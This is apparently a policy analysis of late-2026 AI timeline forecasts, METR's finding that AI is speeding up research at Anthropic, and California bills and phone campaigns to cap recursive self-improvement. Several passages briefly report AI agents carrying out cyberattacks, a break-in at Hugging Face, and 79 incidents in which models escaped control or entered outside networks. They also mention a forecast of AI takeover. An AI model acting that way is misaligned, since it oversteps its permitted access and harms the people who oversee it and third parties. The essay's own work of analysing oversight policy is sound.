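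Many people disagree about how long the gap between SAR and TED AI will be. Zvi Mowshowitz expects it to be short because he thinks an AI that can do AI research can build the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with longer timelines usually dispute this. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which may take a long time to collect. The evidence behind the November forecast comes mostly from AI research, so it can't settle the question.

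### How the forecast moved during 2026

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027, so his forecast had moved up by about a year in less than three months.

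The biggest reason was METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving at Anthropic. The forecasters took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters then tried several ways of estimating when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
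|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
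| Run the existing model and keep only the scenarios with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gave a later date when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the model's scenarios grew more slowly under that requirement.

Most of these methods depend on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters also tried to work out why their model had been so wrong and reached no firm conclusion. An error that large is good evidence that AI is moving faster than they thought, but it is also a reason to trust the model's next predicted date less.

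### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute got very different answers from a panel it polled in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) said 2047.

That is about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, for a milestone that sounds slightly easier, since a 90th-percentile professional is not a top expert. Some of the gap may come from the word "every", because a single difficult occupation could delay the milestone. The panel also answered months before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters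 and the general public had underestimated it the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it gives little indication of whether to move them by three years or twenty.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also said in a podcast that takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Many AIs working together might take over before any of them was superintelligent, and people might build superintelligence and keep control of it. For a campaign to prevent extinction, Christiano's forecast is arguably more relevant than a forecast of superintelligence, and it leaves less time.

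Mowshowitz sees a bit under a 50% chance of SAR in 2027, and would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He warns against any plan that needs the crucial events to happen in 2027. Squads that expect everything to be decided by May may have trouble finding callers in June, when a California bill would still need votes.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

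A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives the AI Futures Project's figure of about 1.7.

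The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment, so it had little reason to exaggerate, but outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

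If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training, so for overall progress to double, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of each, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a figure of 12.

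Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later changed his mind. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its frontier models, which he finds hard to believe. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates from this that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. He thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. He also thinks Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause.

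The OpenAI question seems better than asking people to estimate the speed-up as a multiple, since it makes them think about what they would give up. But it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already provided, and it is about a different company. A speed-up of between 1.1 and 1.7 times seems plausible.

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after this stage. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

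That doesn't mean OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no such break in trend. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

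### How a cap could cause a delay

A cap could weaken the feedback in recursive self-improvement by limiting how much research AI does or how much computing power that research uses.

Here is a simple example. Suppose TED AI is three years of progress away at the old pace, meaning the pace before AI was much help. AI currently makes progress $s$ times as fast as that, and $s$ doubles with every two years' worth of progress. This is slower growth than from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. Counting from 1 December 2026, the number of years until TED AI is:

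$$t = \frac{2}{s \ln 2}\left(1 - 2^{-3/2}\right)$$

If $s$ is 1.7 today, TED AI arrives in early January 2028, which fits the November forecast. If $s$ is 1.1, it arrives in August 2028. In the table, a "freeze" holds the speed-up at its level when the cap starts, and a "ban" returns research to the old pace.

| Speed-up today | Cap | Delay if it starts on 1 May 2027 | Delay if it starts on 1 January 2028 |
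|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Freeze | 3.5 months | Less than a day |
| 1.7 | Ban | 18 months | 17 days |
| 1.1 | Freeze | 8 months | 2 months |
| 1.1 | Ban | 15 months | 10 months |

If the forecast behind the campaign is right, an ordinary California statute that takes effect on 1 January 2028 would barely delay TED AI, even if officials used it that day to ban all automated research. Superintelligence would still be some way off, and a ban might delay it, but officials would be regulating companies whose AI could already match top experts. An ordinary statute would be more useful if AI is speeding up research less than METR thinks. The campaign therefore has to hope for slower progress than forecast or ask for a law that takes effect immediately.

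These delays depend heavily on the assumption that the speed-up keeps growing. If it stays at 1.1, even a ban from 1 May 2027 would gain less than three months. The delay would be longer if people who had to go back to working without AI fell below their old pace. Cotra's point about easy ideas suggests they might, because only the harder problems would be left.

A limit on computing power has an advantage here because it works whoever does the research. If labour and experiments matter equally, halving the computing power for experiments slows the search for better methods by about 29%. If Tadepalli is right that extra experiments explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, a limit on computing power would still work, but a limit on AI labour alone would miss much of that acceleration. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee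 who thinks much of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. If so, officials would have to keep lowering the limit.

### Moving the research elsewhere

AI companies already run many of their models in data centres outside California, so a cap that applied only to chips inside the state would achieve very little. It would have to apply to the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, based in San Francisco, and Google, based in Mountain View, make the strongest public models, so a cap on all three wouldn't simply hand the lead to an American rival. Google might be the hardest to hold to it, because much of its AI research already happens in London.

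A company could also move its headquarters, but this would itself cause some delay, because moving the people who know how to train a frontier model would take months and some of them would refuse to go. California could make moving less attractive by applying the cap to any developer that sells AI in the state. It already bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, including pigs raised in other states, and the US Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2023. A cap tied to sales would have less effect on a company that was willing to give up some 40 million potential customers, or that had nothing to sell yet and was working towards superintelligence in private.

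China is a harder problem, because California law can't bind a company that doesn't need California. If Chinese developers are six months behind and make progress independently, the cap would delay superintelligence by at most six months, however long it holds back American companies. The 18-month delay in the table would shrink to six months, and a Chinese company would reach superintelligence first.

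The best reply is that Chinese progress partly depends on American work. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights too. If so, a cap would slow both countries, because China would have less to steal. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American work, so the delay in China could be anywhere from zero to most of the delay in the United States. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which California can't negotiate.

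### Disguised research and progress without RSI

METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to enforce a cap on automated research. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, researchers from both organizations were still very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence after eleven weeks. They also disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

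Anthropic's safety policy sets another threshold: progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Lawyers would have the same kind of argument over California's standby cap.

A company that disguised its automated research would be even harder to check. But research on this scale takes a lot of chips and many employees who know what the chips are used for, and SB 53 already protects some employees who report a serious danger. A company that had to keep its automated research small enough to hide would also get less out of it, so a cap would still cause some delay even with some cheating.

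The last objection is that AI can improve quickly without RSI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. AI was doing far less AI research then than it does now. People could find another such method during a cap, and a cap that covered only automated research would not restrict it. Even in the example with an 18-month delay, people working at the old pace reach TED AI in July 2029.

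So a cap on RSI could only delay superintelligence, which is all the campaign says it wants. Holding AI below a given level would take a limit on the models themselves, and the limit OpenAI has proposed, based on pretraining loss, has weaknesses. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that the industry must avoid RSI without human oversight, but also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Lorica adds that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models. They might then make up much of the lost time as soon as the limit rose, unless the state also capped the research.

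## Responses and rival demands, 18 November to early December 2026

The published reactions to the agency's report are nearly all friendly, partly because Newsom's office chose which ones to publish. The office published its collection on 19 November, one day after releasing the 85-page report, and took most of it from posts on X. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said his good opinion of the incident reporting came from "a quick first read". The people quoted know the subject well, but few can have spent long on the details.

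Some of them had also already been asking for these policies. AVERI exists to promote outside auditing of frontier AI, and it particularly liked the pairing of state standards with independent checks. The Governor of California quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, calling the report "a full-throated endorsement" of them. Freedman congratulated Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers, on the result. People who have argued for a policy are likely to welcome a report recommending it, so their support is weak evidence that the policy would work. Bullock's praise for the shutdown proposals is stronger evidence, because he had expected to find them silly.

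Several of them wanted the state to hurry. AVERI wrote that frontier AI "is not waiting on the legislative calendar" and asked Newsom to call a special session or use powers he already has. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project asked Newsom and the Legislature to act now, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Freedman expected arguments about cost, timing and the powers of the states, but thought "the time for navel-gazing is over". Jay Shooster, who runs the group Citizen Safe AI, wrote that Newsom, who has presidential ambitions, could become "one of the most important people in history" by getting the proposals enacted.

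### Becerra's position

Xavier Becerra's opinion matters more than any of these because he becomes governor on 4 January and will hold the office for most of the call campaign. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines Newsom laid* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements that Newsom had called for that day.

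Two months later, after the election, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He said California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and that this would begin to change in January. He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

That list includes neither a cap on RSI nor transparency about automated AI R&D, the two recommendations most likely to delay superintelligence. A governor-elect who was keen on them would probably have mentioned at least one, though Becerra may have just been brief, and he did say that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". Callers who want the cap can't assume that his support for the report includes it.

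Becerra has another reason to like the report. During his campaign, according to CalMatters, he supported funding for CalCompute, a planned public cloud service that would give more people access to computing power for AI. The agency suggests paying for it with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors. A bill could easily include the auditors, the funding and the shutdown power but leave out the cap, and Becerra could then say, with some justification, that he had kept his promise.

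### What the AI companies want

The two best-known developers in San Francisco gave Newsom their views before the report came out. Anthropic wrote to him on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). The table compares their positions with the agency's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | The agency |
|---|---|---|---|
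| Auditors working inside AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must be able to shut their models down | Yes, but also wants narrower controls | Yes | Yes, and they must demonstrate it |
| Who could force a company to stop | A court, at the attorney general's request | Does not back court orders | The state |

Under the scheme Stanciuc describes, outside evaluators would tell California's attorney general about the risks they found in a model. If a risk looked capable of causing a catastrophe soon, the attorney general could ask a court to pause the model. The court could block its release, its use inside the company or any further work on it.

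Anthropic's version would be slower than an order from a state official, though judges can act within a day or so when they have to. It also seems to reach further, because it would let a court stop training even when the developer has its model under control. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) describes the agency's shutdown authority as being for an imminent danger that the developer "cannot or will not contain", so a developer in control of its model could presumably keep training it. That makes Anthropic's version more useful to someone who wants delay.

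Anthropic agreed that every leading company should be able to switch its models off quickly, but warned that a law that covered only shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred smaller steps, such as turning off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. These would suit most of this year's incidents better than a full shutdown, and a company has less reason to delay them.

Anthropic also wants developers to pay for auditors through a state-run fund instead of hiring them directly. The agency suggests that the Legislature consider having state officials assign the auditors. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, so the pressure presumably comes from needing access, which a fund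 alone wouldn't fix. An auditor with a state assignment and a legal right to see the models would have less to fear from annoying the company.

After the report was published, Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see it move the conversation forward on independent evaluation and similar issues. Cuéllar had helped lead the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. His statement was polite and committed Anthropic to very little. Neither it nor Stanciuc's account of the October letters includes Anthropic's or OpenAI's view on the cap, which could cost them more than any other recommendation.

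That week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks its agents had carried out. The lawsuit probably made OpenAI less keen on a law that would let the attorney general ask a court to block its models.

Google, Meta and the industry's trade groups do not seem to have responded to the report in public by early December. The best clue to their views is a dispute in Massachusetts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a state Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. OpenAI may have disliked some detail of it, since it told Newsom that it supports auditors inside companies. But that letter doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and the companies' real positions will become clear only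 when they start asking for amendments in Sacramento.

Readers have so far responded favorably to the report, and its opponents have not responded publicly. The most serious public criticism comes from people who think the report is too weak.

### Newsom looks for a partner

On 23 November, the day the call campaign began, Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. The new Legislature doesn't meet until 7 December, so its members, some of them new to the Capitol, would have only 16 days to pass it.

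The regular session was very unlikely to produce a law in time for Newsom to sign. Without a waiver of the 31-day waiting period, a bill introduced on 7 December could not advance until three days after he left office. To sign a law, he therefore needed either that waiver or a special session.

Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety as Time in Office Runs* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying of a special session, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." Focal News is an unsigned local site, but its account fits what Newsom said a week later. A governor can call a special session alone, but he can't make legislators vote for his bill. Legislative leaders had not publicly committed themselves. If they had let a session end without a law, Newsom would have shown publicly, in his last month as governor, that he couldn't get one passed.

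By 1 December Newsom had a smaller plan. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he told a Politico event in San Francisco that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an executive order "amplifying" them the following week. The order would let state agencies begin their administrative work before the bills passed. He still thought a special session would be ideal because the laws could take effect immediately, though only urgency statutes do. But he said Becerra was now more likely to call one, if Becerra decided it was needed. Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately respond when CalMatters asked about this.

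The order could still be useful because it can direct officials to draft rules, plan for new staff and decide who would take emergency calls, even though an executive order can't give the state a new power to shut down a private company's model. For example, the agency wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the Office of Emergency Services would need weekend staff to make much use of the faster reports. Rules like those for certifying auditors take months to write, so starting early could save more time than any plausible number of phone calls.

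The drawback is that officials would be preparing for laws whose wording might change. Work on auditors would probably still be useful, because SB 813 already requires most of it, but work on a cap is much more likely to be wasted. Becerra could also drop the order in January. Newsom bristled when a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, and said he was doing his job running the current one.

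As of 5 December, there were no reports that he had signed the order or that anyone had called a special session. The signing was not expected yet, since the week he had in mind starts on 7 December.

### AI Special Session's demands

AI Special Session, a separate campaign that also asks people to phone officials, wants the state to go further and act sooner than the agency recommended.

| | AI Special Session | The 23,552-call drive |
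|---|---|---|
| Who it wants to act | Newsom first, then the Legislature | The Legislature |
| What it wants | A special session that enacts the recommendations and an immediate cap on automated AI R&D | A law based on the recommendations, which include only a standby power to cap RSI |
| Deadline | Before Newsom leaves on 4 January 2027 | 1 May 2027 |
| What supporters do | Make three calls, in about five minutes | Call their own legislators and recruit other callers |

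If AI is speeding up research as much as the AI Futures Project thinks, the earlier date makes a big difference. In an example where AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before and the speed-up keeps growing, freezing the speed-up on 1 May 2027 would delay TED AI by 3.5 months, while freezing it on 1 January would delay it by 7. With a speed-up of only 1.1 today, the delays would be 8 and 11 months.

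Passing a cap that early would be hard. An immediate cap needs two thirds of each house, and some members would have been in office for less than four weeks. Lawmakers would also have to write it without the data the agency wants to collect first, and a cap that is easy to avoid would not delay superintelligence, whatever date it started.

The campaign also directs its first demand at Newsom, who mostly agrees with it. He says he would love to hold a special session but lacks a partner. Another call to him won't give him one, but a call to a legislator might, if the caller asks the legislator to press Assembly or Senate leaders for a special session. Those leaders have good reason to listen because they need their colleagues' votes to keep their posts.

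AI Special Session has one practical advantage in that its sign-up form collects ZIP codes. It promises to email people when it needs action in their district. If enough people sign up, it can contact supporters in committee members' districts shortly before the committee votes.

The two campaigns don't compete much, since a caller can ask for both a special session and the recommendations. They differ mainly on the cap, so callers need to be clear about it. If a staff member writes down "supports AI safety" for everyone, a request that Becerra's four promises would fully satisfy, legislators will learn that callers want a bill but not that some of them care about the cap.

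A special session under Becerra would cause more trouble for the drive. If he called one in January and the main votes came at the end of February, the drive would, on its schedule, have made only 12% of its calls by 1 March, and most of the rest would reach legislators who had already voted. The organiser would do better to drop the S-curve as soon as Becerra names a date.

### The drive's first week

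The campaign's first milestone was 50 calls by 1 December. No public count of its calls seems to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached 50 by then.

Thanksgiving on 26 November and the state holiday the next day left four working days between the announcement and the milestone, though callers could have left voicemail on the other days. The target needed only 25 people to call both of their legislators, which an organiser with a few keen friends could have arranged. Reaching it would have shown that the campaign existed, while falling short would have been a bad sign, though one bad week so early wouldn't prove much.

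Publishing a count of calls would help the campaign recruit and help others judge it. ControlAI publishes a total for the messages its supporters send. For the California drive, a count by district would be more useful than a statewide total because it would show which offices nobody had called. The count would have to rely on callers' own reports, since a website can record that someone clicked on a phone number but not whether they went through with the call.

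### Earlier call drives

The 2024 call campaign for SB 1047 is the closest precedent. Supporters asked Californians to call before 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee was due to decide whether to send the bill to the full Assembly for a vote. They said calling would take no more than five minutes.

A person who watched someone make one of the calls said that it lasted about ten seconds and that the office asked no questions, not even the caller's name. Another supporter called the office of Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee, and explained that he lived in her district but couldn't vote. The staff member noted his support and wished him a great day. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that some California offices simply tally calls without checking who is calling. This makes it easy for supporters to add to the count, though a sceptical legislator could easily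 discount it.

The organisers also wrongly said at first that misinformation and lobbying had stalled the bill in the committee. A reader pointed out that every bill that would cost the state more than $150,000 goes into the suspense file until the committee has considered the budget, and the organisers corrected the post. A caller who had repeated the original claim to Wicks's staff would have looked badly informed about the staff's own committee.

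The committee let the bill through, but its supporters had to accept several amendments:

- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division to oversee AI companies. Some of that body's work went to the Government Operations Agency, which wrote the 2026 recommendations.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had met their commitments.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after a harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.
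- Lying to the state brought a civil penalty instead of a criminal one.
- A company that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model had no duties under the bill.

Nobody seems to have published how many people called, and there is no way to know whether the bill would have failed without the calls. They clearly didn't keep the bill intact, and could hardly have done so, since a committee can't learn from a tally of supporters which parts they care about. One supporter thought afterwards that 300 people asking the committee to make the same change or keep the same clause might have made a difference. He regretted that people worried about AI risk had not agreed beforehand on what was most important to keep.

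Three hundred calls from people in the right districts, asking a committee to keep the power to cap RSI, would be a much better goal for the current drive than its total of 23,552. They might do more to delay superintelligence than thousands of calls that only expressed support for the bill.

The 2025 campaign against a federal moratorium had a clearer result. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Advocacy groups asked people to call their senators, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

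It is hard to tell how much the calls contributed, because 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and no reliable total of the calls seems to exist. On Dickens's model, a few thousand calls more or less would have made no difference to a vote as lopsided as 99 to 1. If calls mattered, they probably did so in the days before the vote, when a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years was falling apart. Opponents of the moratorium also had an easier task than the California callers, because they needed the Senate only to remove one provision from a bill, while the callers need both houses to pass a new law with its strongest parts intact.

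## The bills of December 2026 and what stands in their way

The Legislature opened its new session on 7 December 2026. Two Bay Area state senators, Josh Becker of Menlo Park and Jerry McNerney of Pleasanton, introduced bills to slow recursive self-improvement (RSI), which gave callers their first bills to ask for. Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. McNerney introduced two bills. One would temporarily pause RSI development, and the other would require continuous oversight by the outside evaluators provided for in SB 813, which he also wrote.

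KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The station originally credited the whole package to one lawmaker, so it is probably McNerney's two bills. The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* predicted that Becker's would be the main bill for slowing AI down.

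The early press accounts give no bill numbers and little of the wording. All three bills were at the first stage, and without a waiver no committee can act on them before 7 January. More may follow, since Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills. One of the four could be Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that she promised a comprehensive package "as soon as we are back in session" at an October hearing on SB 53.

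### How the Keeping Human Control of AI Act would work

The fullest account is Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker is the bill's author. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsors, which in Sacramento means outside backers who help draft and promote a bill. Bonta's interest comes partly from his lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they got into outside networks.

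The bill has three main parts:

- Leading developers would publish a report every month on their most advanced models, including how much computing power goes to safety and how much to making AI more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- A cap would limit the share of computing power that a company devotes to RSI.
- A company would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

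The California Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the wait every quarter and could adjust both.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but didn't name them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are presumably among them, but the bill needs a clear test of which labs it covers. A lab that is catching up can improve faster than the leader, so a ranking by speed might leave out the company with the most dangerous model. A lab that slowed down to obey the cap might also drop to sixth place and no longer be covered. A list based on computing power, which SB 53 already uses to define frontier models, would avoid both problems.

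The figures in this example of the cap are all invented. A lab has a million chips and uses 300,000 of them for AI agents that design and test its next model. The cap is 20%, so the lab has to move 100,000 chips to other work, such as serving customers. Meanwhile, it buys enough chips to increase its total by 20% a quarter.

| Quarter | Total chips | RSI chips allowed under a 20% cap | Cap needed to hold RSI at 200,000 chips |
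|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 1,200,000 | 240,000 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1,440,000 | 288,000 | 13.9% |
| 4 | 1,728,000 | 345,600 | 11.6% |

By the fourth quarter the lab could use more chips for RSI than it did before the law. The cap has to fall nearly every quarter just to stay as strict as it was, so the quarterly review is essential. An office that mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes would conduct that review, and it would have to fight five rich companies over each cut. It would be simpler to cap the number of chips, or to write a falling percentage into the bill so that the office had to act only if it wanted to loosen the limit.

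A fixed wait, by contrast, becomes stricter as RSI speeds up, even if state officials don't notice the speedup. Suppose the wait is 60 days. A lab that builds a new generation every six months would then need about eight months, a third longer. If RSI had cut the interval to six weeks, the same wait would make each generation take almost two and a half times as long. The weak spot is the word "new", because a lab could update one model every week and say it was still the same model.

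Definitions would also be a problem for the monthly reports. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could count the work toward either goal. Still, officials would see the figures every month instead of every three months, and the evaluators could at least insist that a company use the same definition each time.

### An immediate limit or a standby power

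A day later, another Focal News article, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), described the bill differently. In this account, the Office of Emergency Services could intervene if AI was found to be accelerating at a pace that might threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models or make companies use a percentage of their computing power to reduce risks. "Certain regulatory findings by lawmakers" would trigger this authority, and officials might work with companies on alternatives first.

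On the first account, the limits would apply once the law took effect, while on the second they look much more like the agency's standby cap. The phrase about lawmakers' findings is confusing, since legislators don't normally make regulatory findings. If it refers to statements in the bill that RSI is already dangerous, the power would be available from the first day. If the Office of Emergency Services has to make the findings later, companies could contest them first.

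Even a standby version might be easier to use than the agency's. The agency's trigger is a material risk of catastrophe, which is very hard to prove, while METR has already tried to measure the pace of progress. Officials would still have to show that the pace threatened security or control, and the companies would dispute that. The text of the bill will settle which account is right, so people who want delay have reason to read that part before calling.

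McNerney's pause would be stricter than either, at least while it lasted. But a pause can't delay superintelligence for much longer than it lasts unless something else replaces it, and the accounts do not give the length of this one.

The table compares the bills with the agency's report. A dash means the press accounts don't mention the subject, though the bills may cover it.

| | Agency's report | Becker | McNerney |
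|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on RSI | Standby power to impose a cap | Cap and waiting period, possibly only after official findings | Temporary pause |
| Minimum safety standards | Yes | – | Probably |
| Outside evaluators | Work inside companies | Verify monthly reports | Oversee development continuously |
| Shutdown | Verified protocols, and the state can order a shutdown | – | Companies must have plans |
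| Wider incident reporting | Yes | – | – |
| Disclosure about automated AI R&D | Yes | Monthly figures on computing power | – |

The bills go further than the report on recursive self-improvement, which weakens the complaint that California proposes only to think about a cap. They seem to do less than the report on emergencies. A shutdown plan that only the company can use is weaker than a state order, and neither senator's bills appear to widen incident reporting, which is odd after 79 more incidents at OpenAI. Another lawmaker may be working on both issues.

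Splitting the report's proposals across several bills means that a fight over the cap needn't block the provisions on auditors. It also makes it easier for legislators to pass everything except the cap, so callers should name Becker's bill and McNerney's pause and say they want the limit on RSI to start at once.

### The calls and the 2027 calendar

If 2027 follows the same timetable as 2025, the bills will reach committees in the spring, the floor of the first house around the end of May, and the second house in the summer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 813 on 29 April 2025 (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025) gives the dates of the later stages for another AI bill, which would have set up an AI programme under the attorney general. The last column of the table uses the logistic curve fitted to Ben AI Safety's milestones.

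| Stage | Date | Calls planned in the two weeks before the same date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Committees may first act on a bill from 7 December | 7 January 2027 | About 130 |
| Policy committee, first house | 29 April 2025 (SB 813) | About 7,100 |
| Fiscal committee deadline, first house | 23 May 2025 | None |
| Passed the first house | 28 May 2025 (SB 69) | None |
| Policy committee, second house | 15 July 2025 (SB 69) | None |
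| Appropriations Committee, second house | 29 August 2025 (SB 69) | None |
| Governor's signature | 29 September 2025 (SB 53) | None |

The calls would peak at about the right time for the first committee, but only by chance, because the organiser chose the dates without consulting a bill or a legislative calendar. After that, there would be no calls for any floor vote or for the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which blocked SB 69 on 29 August 2025, three months after the Senate had passed it.

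Becker's bill could easily end up in the same place. He says the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided, and reviewing the cap every quarter would require new staff, so the bill will almost certainly cost the state enough to go into the suspense file. The Legislature could charge the companies fees to cover these costs, removing the obvious excuse for holding the bill there. The drive would do better to stop at 10,000 calls in May and save the rest for August than to reach 23,552 on schedule.

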